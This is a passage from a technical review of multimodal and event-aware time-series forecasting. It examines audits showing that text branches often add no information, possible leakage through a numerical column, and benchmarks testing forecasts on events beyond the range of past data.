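The scenario accounted for almost all of the language models' advantage. With past values and a description of the series, GPT-4o chose the right direction in 50.7% of short-term tasks. Adding the summary of past events barely changed this (50.5%), while adding the scenario instead raised it to 78.5%. Another model, Mixtral, dropped from 78.4% to 71.4% accuracy when it was given past events as well as the scenario. Human experts who had the past events but no scenario were right in 53 to 68% of cases, depending on the subject, so the summaries contained some clues that the models missed.

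Jang and colleagues had a language model write the scenarios from information about the forecast period itself, so the scenarios are broadly correct by construction. EIA had no such information when it guessed how long the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed. These figures therefore measure only how well a forecaster can predict the effect of assumed events on the series, not how well anyone could have forecast at the time. In the counterfactual tasks, even that effect is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

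Direction is also easier to predict than size. On the short-term politics tasks, Qwen's average squared error was 29.1, compared with 18.0 for Chronos-Bolt, even though Qwen had the scenario and was far better at predicting direction across the benchmark. GPT-4o did better than both, at 13.5. EIA's May outlook similarly appears to have overestimated how much a longer closure would affect oil prices.

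Jang and colleagues also checked for leakage by comparing Qwen's accuracy on energy tasks from before and after its training cutoff. Accuracy was 54.6% before and 54.3% after. But with only 50 tasks from each period, the margin of error is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one on TimesX.

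## A 2026 audit of whether forecasting models use their text

The language models in the previous section read past values and text together in one prompt. Other forecasters are numerical models with an added text branch, in which a language model converts each text into a list of numbers that the forecaster combines with the past values. To show that the text helps, researchers usually run the model once with the text branch on and once with it off, and attribute the difference in error to the text.

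*Time-MMD* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in more than 1,000 experiments. Its benchmark pairs series from nine domains, including US gasoline prices, flu cases and unemployment, with text from official reports and web searches. Adding the text lowered the error in 95% of the experiments and cut the mean squared error (MSE) by more than 15% on average. Oddly, the choice of language model hardly mattered. BERT, a small model from 2018, did about as well as the far more capable Llama 3 8B.

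An on-off comparison can't show that the words matter, because switching off the text branch also removes any effect it has regardless of the words. Suppose a numerical model's forecasts are always 5 units too low, and the text branch learns to add 5 whatever it receives. Turning the branch on improves the forecasts, but blank text would improve them just as much. To test whether the words matter, a researcher has to leave the branch on and change the text.

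### Five replacements for the text

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics or Structure?*, did this for three models with reported gains on Time-MMD:

- MM-TSFlib, the software released with the benchmark, makes a numerical forecast and adds a term calculated from the text.
- TaTS gives the text's numbers to the forecasting model as extra series alongside the past values.
- Aurora is a time-series foundation model pretrained on both series and text. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Aurora*, designed it to pick out the few words that matter and use them to guide how it reads the history.

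The auditors removed the text or replaced it with the phrase "Time series data point.", text from another date, text from another domain (such as trade reports for flu cases), or a sentence listing the future values. They kept all numerical inputs the same. They tested nine domains and four horizons with three random seeds, and ran MM-TSFlib and TaTS with eight underlying forecasting models. They also retrained MM-TSFlib and TaTS on each version of the text, so that the systems could learn that the sentence listing future values contained the answers.

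The table gives the change in average MSE compared with the original text.

| Text | Aurora | MM-TSFlib | TaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.02% | +0.05% | 0.00% |
| Constant phrase | +0.03% | +0.16% | 0.00% |
| From another date | 0.00% | −0.01% | 0.00% |
| From another domain | −0.01% | −0.03% | 0.00% |
| Future values | +0.02% | −0.14% | 0.00% |
| Text branch off | 0.00% | +1.87% | +7.5% |

Every replacement changed the average error by less than 0.2%. Switching off the branch raised the error for MM-TSFlib and TaTS, so the branch improved their forecasts, but the improvement did not depend on the words.

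About 95% of the total error comes from one domain, US disaster and emergency grants, so these averages mostly reflect that domain. In other domains, the changes for MM-TSFlib were sometimes much larger. For the US trade balance, substituting text from another domain lowered the error by 13% with one underlying model, and substituting the constant phrase raised it by 11% with another. If the original text were useful, nearly all the replacements would have raised the error. Changes in both directions look more like random variation between training runs. For Aurora, the average changes are between −0.4% and +0.9% when the nine domains are weighted equally.

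The zeros for TaTS are suspicious for a different reason. Retraining a network on different inputs normally changes its error at least slightly, but with most of the underlying models the error stayed the same to a hundredth of a percent in every domain. Sridhar and colleagues had already fixed a fault in the released code that kept the part of TaTS that processes text from learning. Something else may still have kept the text from reaching the forecast. If so, the TaTS result is due to a software fault and shows little about the value of the text.

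### The numerical column

Time-MMD's files also contain a numerical column, p. For each date, it holds a forecast that a language model made from earlier values of the series, and it behaves much like a running average. MM-TSFlib and TaTS both blend it into their forecasts:

MM-TSFlib: forecast = (1 − w) × model's forecast + w × (text term + p), with w = 0.1

TaTS: forecast = (1 − w) × model's forecast + w × p, with w = 0.5

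In TaTS, the text enters through the model's own forecast. Switching off the text branch sets w to 0 in both systems, which also removes the column. Suppose the underlying model in TaTS forecasts 110, the column contains 100 and the outcome is 102. The blended forecast is 105, an error of 3. With the branch off, the forecast is 110, an error of 8. The text appears to have cut the error by more than half, but the entire reduction came from the column.

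With blank text and the column still in place, MM-TSFlib kept 97% of its gain and TaTS kept all of it. The results for individual domains also fit this explanation. Switching off the branch in TaTS raised the error for flu cases with all eight underlying models, by 6 to 34%, but lowered it for gasoline prices with all eight, by 2 to 33%. A running average is a reasonable predictor of flu cases, which return to their usual level after each outbreak, but a poor predictor of a price that tends to stay near its latest value.

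Sridhar and colleagues also kept the text and set the column to zero. MM-TSFlib's error rose by 1.5%, nearly as much as with the whole branch off, and they concluded that the column accounts for its gain. However, the zeros are still blended into the forecast and pull it towards zero. In the TaTS example, they would turn 110 into 55. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem for TaTS, whose error rose by 20%, but regard it as minor for MM-TSFlib, although it was large in some domains. With one underlying model, zeroing the column raised MM-TSFlib's error for chicken prices by 1,109%, while switching off the whole branch raised it by only 1.2%. This makes the runs with blank text better evidence.

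The column may also leak future data into the forecasts. Both formulas use its entries for the dates being forecast. If each entry was calculated from all the values before its own date, as the audit's description implies, the entry for ten months ahead includes nine months of data from after the forecast origin. A real forecaster would not have that data and so could not achieve the full gain.

### Aurora

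Aurora doesn't read the column, and it showed no gain to explain. Its error with the text branch off was identical to its error with the original text in all nine domains. But blank text changed its error for the trade balance by 3.5%, so the switch that turns off the text branch may not have worked.

Sridhar and colleagues also examined how Aurora processes text internally. Aurora condenses each text into ten lists of numbers and assigns each list a weight. On a scale where 1 means equal weights, it scored about 0.975 for every version of the text, so it weighted the ten lists almost equally. This alone doesn't prove that Aurora ignores the words, since the lists themselves could still change with the text.

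The auditors also ran a more direct test, forecasting the same series with and without the text. The average squared difference between the two forecasts was 0.041. They call this negligible next to Aurora's average MSE of about 8.6, but disaster grants inflate that average, and the MSE is below 0.3 in five of the nine domains. Chance variation is a better benchmark, and zeroing the numerical column, which Aurora never reads, lowered the difference to 0.028, so much of the variation in this measure comes from random sampling. When the text gave the future values, the difference was 0.058. Aurora probably made little use of the text, but these measurements are too noisy to rule out a small effect.

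### Repetitive text and frozen encoders

The audit covers one benchmark, whose text is repetitive. On a scale where 1 means identical, consecutive texts had an average similarity of 0.99 when GPT-2 converted them into numbers and 0.97 when BERT did. Neighbouring texts still scored 0.96 and 0.92 after shuffling, so some of the similarity probably comes from the language models or from stock phrases at the start of the texts.

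These language models were frozen in all three systems, so training on the series did not change them. They also split numbers into fragments that do not preserve the numbers' size, so a list of future values is a weaker test than it seems. Sridhar and colleagues suggest trying a sentence such as "a sharp rise is expected" instead. Gemini's lower error with the TimesX team's new event descriptions suggests that better text can help on the same series.

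A forecasting model can use text even when its language model is frozen. *TAC-Time* (2026) presents a later model built on a frozen GPT. Assigning the texts to random dates made its forecasts consistently worse, and so did fine-tuning the whole language model.

### Weather forecasts in words

In *Fidel-TS*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a clear case where the content of the text mattered. They criticize Time-MMD because most of its series are monthly and its web searches may have retrieved text written after the forecast origin. Their own benchmark uses only information that a forecaster could have in advance, mainly weather forecasts.

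They tested FIATS, a model that reads text about the period it is forecasting, with matching text, with text from random dates and with no text. The table gives the MSE for forecasts one day and one week ahead, and the best history-only result.

| Input | Calgary solar power | German wind and solar power | Weather in Jena, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text | 0.109 / 0.159 | 0.044 / 0.065 | 0.333 / 0.451 |
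| Random text | 0.150 / 0.262 | 0.112 / 0.129 | 0.431 / 0.558 |
| No text | 0.152 / 0.264 | 0.128 / 0.129 | 0.478 / 0.555 |
| Best history-only model | 0.147 / 0.186 | 0.084 / 0.130 | 0.356 / 0.540 |

Matching text was much better than random text in all six comparisons. Random text was about as good as no text in four of them. In the other two, the one-day forecasts for Germany's power and Jena's weather, random text lowered the error by 13% and 10%. For Jena, this was about a third of the improvement that would have been attributed to the text if forecasts with matching text had been compared only with forecasts without text.

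FIATS without text was also a weak baseline. With matching text, FIATS had 6 to 50% lower error than the best history-only model. This gain reflects the value of a weather forecast more than the value of words, since the team did not give any model the same forecast in numerical form. EDF's demand model, for example, takes temperature directly as an input. In the Jena data, the series themselves are weather measurements, so the text contains another forecaster's prediction of much the same thing.

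It also mattered which period the text described. GPT4MTS, which reads only text about the past, did worse than the best history-only model in every test. Text about the future did not always help either. For the California power grid, FIATS was less accurate than the best history-only model at every horizon. Xu and colleagues excluded news, economics and politics because they could not verify that such text would have been available in time, so their results do not show whether news would pass the same test.

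### When text adds information

*Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) compared models with and without text on 14 datasets, eight of them from Time-MMD. History-only models had the lowest MSE on six datasets and the lowest MAE on seven. Chronos had an average MSE of 0.466 without text and 0.471 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

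Text tended to help more when there was more training data and when the numerical model was weaker. But a weak model can benefit from almost any correction, so its larger gain does not show that it learned from the words. These comparisons also only tested models with text against models without it.

Their experiment with artificial series is more convincing. Each series had a change in its trend, its seasonal cycle or its spikes, and the text described the change. In one version the change came at the forecast origin, so only the text revealed it. In the other it came earlier, so the past values already showed it. The table gives the MSE.

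| Change | Only in the text: without → with text | Also in the history: without → with text |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.811 → 0.477 | 0.449 → 0.428 |
| Seasonal cycle | 0.299 → 0.008 | 0.004 → 0.005 |
| Spikes | 3.851 → 3.267 | 5.798 → 5.714 |

Both versions had the text branch, but it helped substantially only when the text contained something new. Similarly, during the French lockdown, information about the event helped most before demand had responded.

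Zhang and colleagues also used the actual future values to write new texts for seven real datasets. The error was lowest when the text gave exact percentage changes, higher when it described the future in general terms or suggested events that might explain it, and highest when it described past values.

### From words to quantities

News reports usually describe a possible price change in words such as "rise significantly" rather than with a figure such as 15.3%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Forecasts*, measured how much this vagueness worsens forecasts. They took share prices, calculated how each series was about to change, and had GPT-5.2 describe the change in words. A forecasting model then received the full text, only the relevant words, or the original statistics as numbers. Removing the irrelevant words lowered the error, and using the numbers lowered it much further.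 Most of the models' attention went to the irrelevant words, even when the text improved the forecast.

Their system, TESS, asks a language model to sort each text into categories that a forecaster can use. The categories cover the change in the average, the change in volatility, the shape of the movement, and its timing and persistence. For the average, the categories come from

(average over the forecast period − average over the recent past) / recent standard deviation

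If the recent average is 100, the standard deviation is 10 and the next period averages 115, the result is 1.5. Thresholds set on the training data determine whether this counts as a mild or a strong rise. The language model predicts the category from the text alone, and the forecaster learns from past cases what each category implies in numbers. TESS also estimates how reliable each prediction is and gives less weight to the less reliable ones.

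TESS's MSE was 29% lower than the best rival's for Bitcoin, 20% lower for share prices and 5% lower for electricity, but 2% higher for the Environment dataset. On Bitcoin, the MSE was 2.27 with the categories and 4.22 without them, while PatchTST, the history-only model inside TESS, scored 3.25. Removing the categories is another on-off comparison, so it does not show whether the forecaster uses their content. Giving it categories from the wrong dates would test that, but would not rule out leakage.

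### Controls for a claim about event text

A study that credits event text with better forecasts should include the following controls:

- Replace the text with text from another date and leave everything else unchanged. The replacement should come from the same time of year, because a winter report in place of a summer one also removes information about the season.
- Keep any numerical input that enters through the text branch in both runs.
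- Try a plain statement of what will happen, such as "sales will double on Friday". If even this doesn't improve the forecast, the fault may lie in the model and not in the real text.
- Supply the same information as numbers, such as forecast rainfall or a column marking event days. This separates the value of knowing about the event from the value of reading about it.
- Compare the result with the best history-only forecaster, including one that adapts to its recent errors, and not only with the same model without text.
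- Report each series and the event periods separately, with several training runs, so that one large series or a lucky run can't decide the result.
- Rule out leakage, both in the text and in the language model's training data.

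## Tests on events outside the range of past data

A forecaster who receives an event's size and dates as numbers has no text to misread, but the forecast can still be badly wrong if the event is larger than any in the record or of a new kind. Loki and EventCast both learn an event's effect from earlier instances, but a shop planning its deepest price cut ever has only smaller cuts for them to learn from.

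### Why a good fit can fail beyond the record

In October 2026, a team led from Google published *WhatIf-Bench*, a benchmark that tests such cases on simulated systems. One of its rules for road traffic illustrates the problem. An event multiplies a setting for how imperfectly people drive by a factor f, and exhaust emissions rise from their ordinary value y to

y × e^(0.12(f − 1))

Suppose ordinary emissions are 100 and past events had factors of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The table compares the true emissions with a straight line fitted to those four events, and with a forecast that repeats the outcome of the nearest past event.

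| Factor | True emissions | Straight line | Nearest past event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 113 | 108 | 113 |
| 4 | 143 | 148 | 143 |
| 6 | 182 | 187 | 182 |
| 8 | 232 | 227 | 232 |
| 13 | 422 | 326 | 232 |
| 20 | 978 | 464 | 232 |

Inside the observed range, the line is off by at most about 5. If measurements vary randomly by that much, four events are too few to show whether the true relation is a line or a curve. At a factor of 20, the line gives less than half the true value. But a forecast that assumes a curve would be far too high if the real effect levelled off at 250.

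The last column resembles the behaviour of XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. A tree sorts inputs into ranges and gives each range a fixed value learned from past outcomes. Every factor above 8 falls into the top range, so the forecast stops rising.

The forecasts of some neural networks also have a ceiling. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the internal values h₁, h₂, … that produce the forecast always lie between −1 and 1. If the forecast is b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, it cannot exceed b + |w₁| + |w₂| + …, however extreme the input. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM to predict river flow in 196 Swiss catchments and then gave it artificial rainstorms of increasing intensity. The ceiling on its forecasts was well below the most extreme flows in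 its training data.

### How WhatIf-Bench works

The team took 100 series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. They ran each simulator under ordinary conditions and then added the effects of events by formula. Each event changes one to five inputs, such as the processor speed in a data centre, for 32 to 512 time steps. Past events multiply an input by 0.1 to 8.

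Each task gives a forecaster the past values, the past inputs and the exact future inputs. In one version, the future event repeats the input values of a past event, and in the other it goes beyond their range. The two versions differ only in the future event. For an input that raises the series, the out-of-range factor is the largest past factor plus 5 to 12, so if the largest was 8, the new one is between 13 and 20. Varying the number of inputs, the number and length of events, and the length of the record produced 37,665 tasks.

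The skill score compares each forecast with one that repeats the last observed value:

skill = 1 − G

where G is the geometric mean, over all tasks, of the model's error divided by the last-value forecast's error. If a model's error is a half of the last-value forecast's in one task and an eighth in another, G is a quarter and the skill is 75%. A skill of 0% means no improvement, and a negative skill means that the model did worse than repeating the last value.

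The last-value forecast was the only one made without event information. Some of a model's skill may therefore come from following the series' ordinary cycles, which a good forecaster using only past values could also do. The scores measure how well models forecast when they know about the event, but not how much that knowledge improves their forecasts.

### Scores on repeated and new events

The team tested language models, time-series foundation models and simple regressions. The rounded figures for t0-gamma and TimesFM are calculated from other reported scores.

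| Method | All tasks | Repeated events | New events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| t0-gamma (foundation model) | 64.5% | 77.3% | 44% |
| TimesFM 3.0 (foundation model) | 61.6% | 75% | 42% |
| TS-ICL (foundation model) | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

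The models' skill ranged from 48 to 85% on repeated events and from −7 to 50% on new ones. Claude's error was 15% of the last-value forecast's error on repeated events and 50% on new ones. The last-value forecast's error also grows with the size of the event, so Claude's absolute error more than tripled from repeated to new events.

Performance on repeated events poorly predicted performance on new ones. TS-ICL did better than t0-gamma on repeated events and far worse on new ones. Tuning XGBoost on the test tasks, which gave it an unfair advantage, raised its skill to 72% on repeated events but only to 16% on new ones.

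When the team used linear regression as the reference instead, the drop from repeated to new events disappeared for four of the seven foundation models. The regression also receives the future inputs, but it does so badly on new events that it is easy to beat, and the result therefore does not mean that the four models extrapolate well.

The drop was much larger for data centres and road traffic than for power grids and water networks. One reason may be that some formulas rise much more steeply than others. In one water-pressure formula, raising the factor from 8 to 20 increases the effect only from 27% to 48%. In a formula for traffic delays, a factor of 8 adds about 13,000 seconds per vehicle, and a factor of 13 adds 3.2 million, or more than five weeks. Delays on real roads don't grow like that, and the team says that the benchmark does not test physics. A low score on such tasks therefore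 partly reflects the choice of formula.

### More events, several causes and longer windows

One past event was usually enough to forecast a repeat. Forecasts of new events improved when the record contained more past events. As the number of past events rose from one to 64, skill on new events rose from 24% to 58% for Claude, from 19% to 42% for Gemini, and from 6% to 35% for Chronos-2.

These comparisons exaggerate the benefit of more events, because tasks with 64 events also differ in other ways, such as having longer records. In tasks that differed only in the number of events, Claude's skill rose from 49% to 61% and TimesFM's rose by about 5 percentage points, but the skill of TiRex-2, another foundation model, fell from 34% to 27%. Linear regression's skill at forecasting repeats in the traffic tasks fell from 80% to 5% with more events, because a line can pass close to two or three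 points on a steep curve but not to many.

Changing several inputs at once made new events much harder to forecast. When one input changed, Claude and Gemini both had a skill of 75%. When five changed, Claude's skill fell to 19% and Gemini's to 15%, below t0-gamma's 27%, and linear regression's fell to −50%. The number of inputs changed made almost no difference for repeated events.

One likely reason is that all the inputs in a past event push the series in the same direction. If a shop always advertises when it cuts prices, its records show the combined effect but little about the separate effects of the price cut and the advertising. The combined effect is enough to forecast another campaign of the same kind, but not one with twice the discount and five times the advertising.

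The effect of a longer forecast window is unclear because the benchmark also lengthens the history. The shortest tasks have 1,024 past values and a window of 128 steps, while the longest have about 8,000 past values and a window of 512 to 864 steps. Skill on new events tended to rise with length, which the team attributes to the larger number of past events in a longer record. But between the second-longest and longest settings, skill fell from 58% to 51% for Claude, from 51% to 45% for TimesFM and from 52% to 35% for Gemini. The team suspects that Gemini handles very long inputs less well. Separating the effects of window and history would require a test that keeps the history length fixed.

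### New kinds of events in CovNovBench

An event can also differ from past ones in kind. Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, published in November, tested six foundation models on 88,476 series from four datasets:

- simulated tumours treated with radiotherapy, chemotherapy or both
- river flow in eastern Germany, with the flow at upstream gauges as the input
- the blood pressure of intensive-care patients, some of whom received blood-pressure drugs or mechanical ventilation
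- a simulated outcome for intensive-care patients under simulated treatments

The table gives the range of average errors across the six models and retail examples of each kind of event. The error is the RMSE divided by the typical size of past one-step changes in the series.

| Future event | Retail example | Tumours | Rivers | Blood pressure | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the past range | a discount used before | 0.53–1.06 | 1.06–1.53 | 0.53–1.06 | 1.14–1.69 |
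| Moderately beyond it | 40% off after discounts below 20% | 0.68–1.29 | 1.90–3.07 | – | – |
| Far beyond it | – | – | 5.41–9.56 | – | – |
| Switch to a new type | "buy one, get one free" instead of a discount | 1.80–2.16 | – | 0.65–1.23 | 1.27–1.69 |
| First event of any type | a product's first discount | 23.05–30.83 | – | 0.82–1.42 | 2.55–2.88 |

Pan and colleagues compared each model's error on new events with its error on familiar events in the same dataset. The error was higher on the new events in 52 of the 54 comparisons. The two exceptions were TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai on the simulated patient outcome after a treatment switch, where the error was about the same. For a tumour's first treatment, errors were roughly 24 to 57 times as large as for familiar treatments.

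The choice of measure accounts for some of that increase. An untreated tumour probably grows smoothly, so its typical past change is small, and dividing by it makes the scaled error large. But the divisor is never less than 0.1, so an error of 23 means the forecast missed the logarithm of the tumour's volume by at least 2.3, which is about a tenfold error in volume if these are natural logarithms. At the steps where treatment changed, four of the six models predicted the direction of growth correctly only 21 to 27% of the time, presumably because they extrapolated the untreated growth.

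The patients' histories contained no earlier example of the treatment from which the models could learn its effect, just as France's data contained no lockdown before the first one. EDF's researchers used data from Italy, and a doctor would similarly rely on what happened to other patients. Pan and colleagues didn't give the models data from other patients, but they suggest adding it, or a written description of the treatment and its expected effect.

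The river results are harder to interpret. Errors were five to seven times as large when upstream flow went far beyond its past range. Part of that increase would occur even without poor extrapolation, because a forecast that is always 10% off misses by more during a flood. The models also had no data on rain that fell between the gauges, which affects the flow downstream.

### Record-breaking weather

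Evidence from weather forecasting is more encouraging. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts for 2022, made two to ten days ahead, from four AI models and the main physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They defined a record as a value beyond anything observed at that place in the same month from 1979 to 2021. The AI models forecast record heat and cold better at almost every horizon, including records broken by a wide margin. Their advantage for wind records shrank as the margin grew. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also found an advantage for record heat, but its results do not rule out limits on how far AI models can extrapolate.

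Zhang and other weather researchers had earlier reported that AI models underestimated record-breaking events, and by more when the record was broken by a larger margin. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that the forecaster's dilemma can produce this pattern even for a perfect forecast of the average. The earlier study also tested models that give a single forecast, while Van Velthoven and colleagues tested models that give a range of outcomes and scored them on all days with the threshold-weighted CRPS.

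A local record temperature may also be less new to these models than it seems, because they learn from weather all over the world and the same temperature has probably occurred elsewhere in the training data. By contrast, the models in WhatIf-Bench have to work out each relation from one short record of data.

### What simulated events leave out

WhatIf-Bench gives the forecaster the event's exact size and duration, which nobody knew during the Iran war. Its events also follow fixed rules, so a repeated event has the same proportional or absolute effect each time. The effect of a real event varies when it recurs, as in France, where the second lockdown reduced electricity demand far less than the first. The scores on repeated events are therefore probably higher than a forecaster could achieve in practice.

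The simulated systems also never reach a limit or change state, as a power grid does when it overloads. Every input affects the series, so the forecaster does not have to work out which ones matter. However, the team replaced all variable names with meaningless labels, so the language models could not use what they learned in training about traffic or data centres. In that respect the benchmark is harder than real life.

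The simulated events in WhatIf-Bench also happen at random, whereas a real shop may cut prices because demand is already falling. Its records will then make discounts look less effective than they are. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested four foundation models on artificial series in which a hidden cause drove both the input and the outcome. Even when the input had no effect, the models predicted that raising it by 1 would raise the outcome by 0.44 to 0.72. When the input varied at random, they correctly predicted no effect. Good scores on WhatIf-Bench therefore do not show that a model would avoid this mistake with a company's own records.

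Models can also underestimate real effects. Bai tested pretrained models on a wind tunnel and a light tunnel whose controls a computer had set at random, and the predicted effects were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8 times the true ones. Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, found that Chronos-2's predicted effects for simulated machines were 0.33 to 0.80 times the true ones. After Won fine-tuned the model on simulated machines for 26 minutes, its predicted effects rose to between 0.83 and 0.96 times the true ones.

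Classical methods were still clearly more accurate than the fine-tuned model on three of the four real systems Won tested. Their advantage was greatest when the forecaster chose the right form of equation. For a simple simulated oscillator, an autoregression with the input added had an error of 1% of the true effect, compared with 67% for the original Chronos-2 and 17% for the fine-tuned one. That autoregression has the same form as the oscillator's equation of motion, which an engineer would know before seeing any data.
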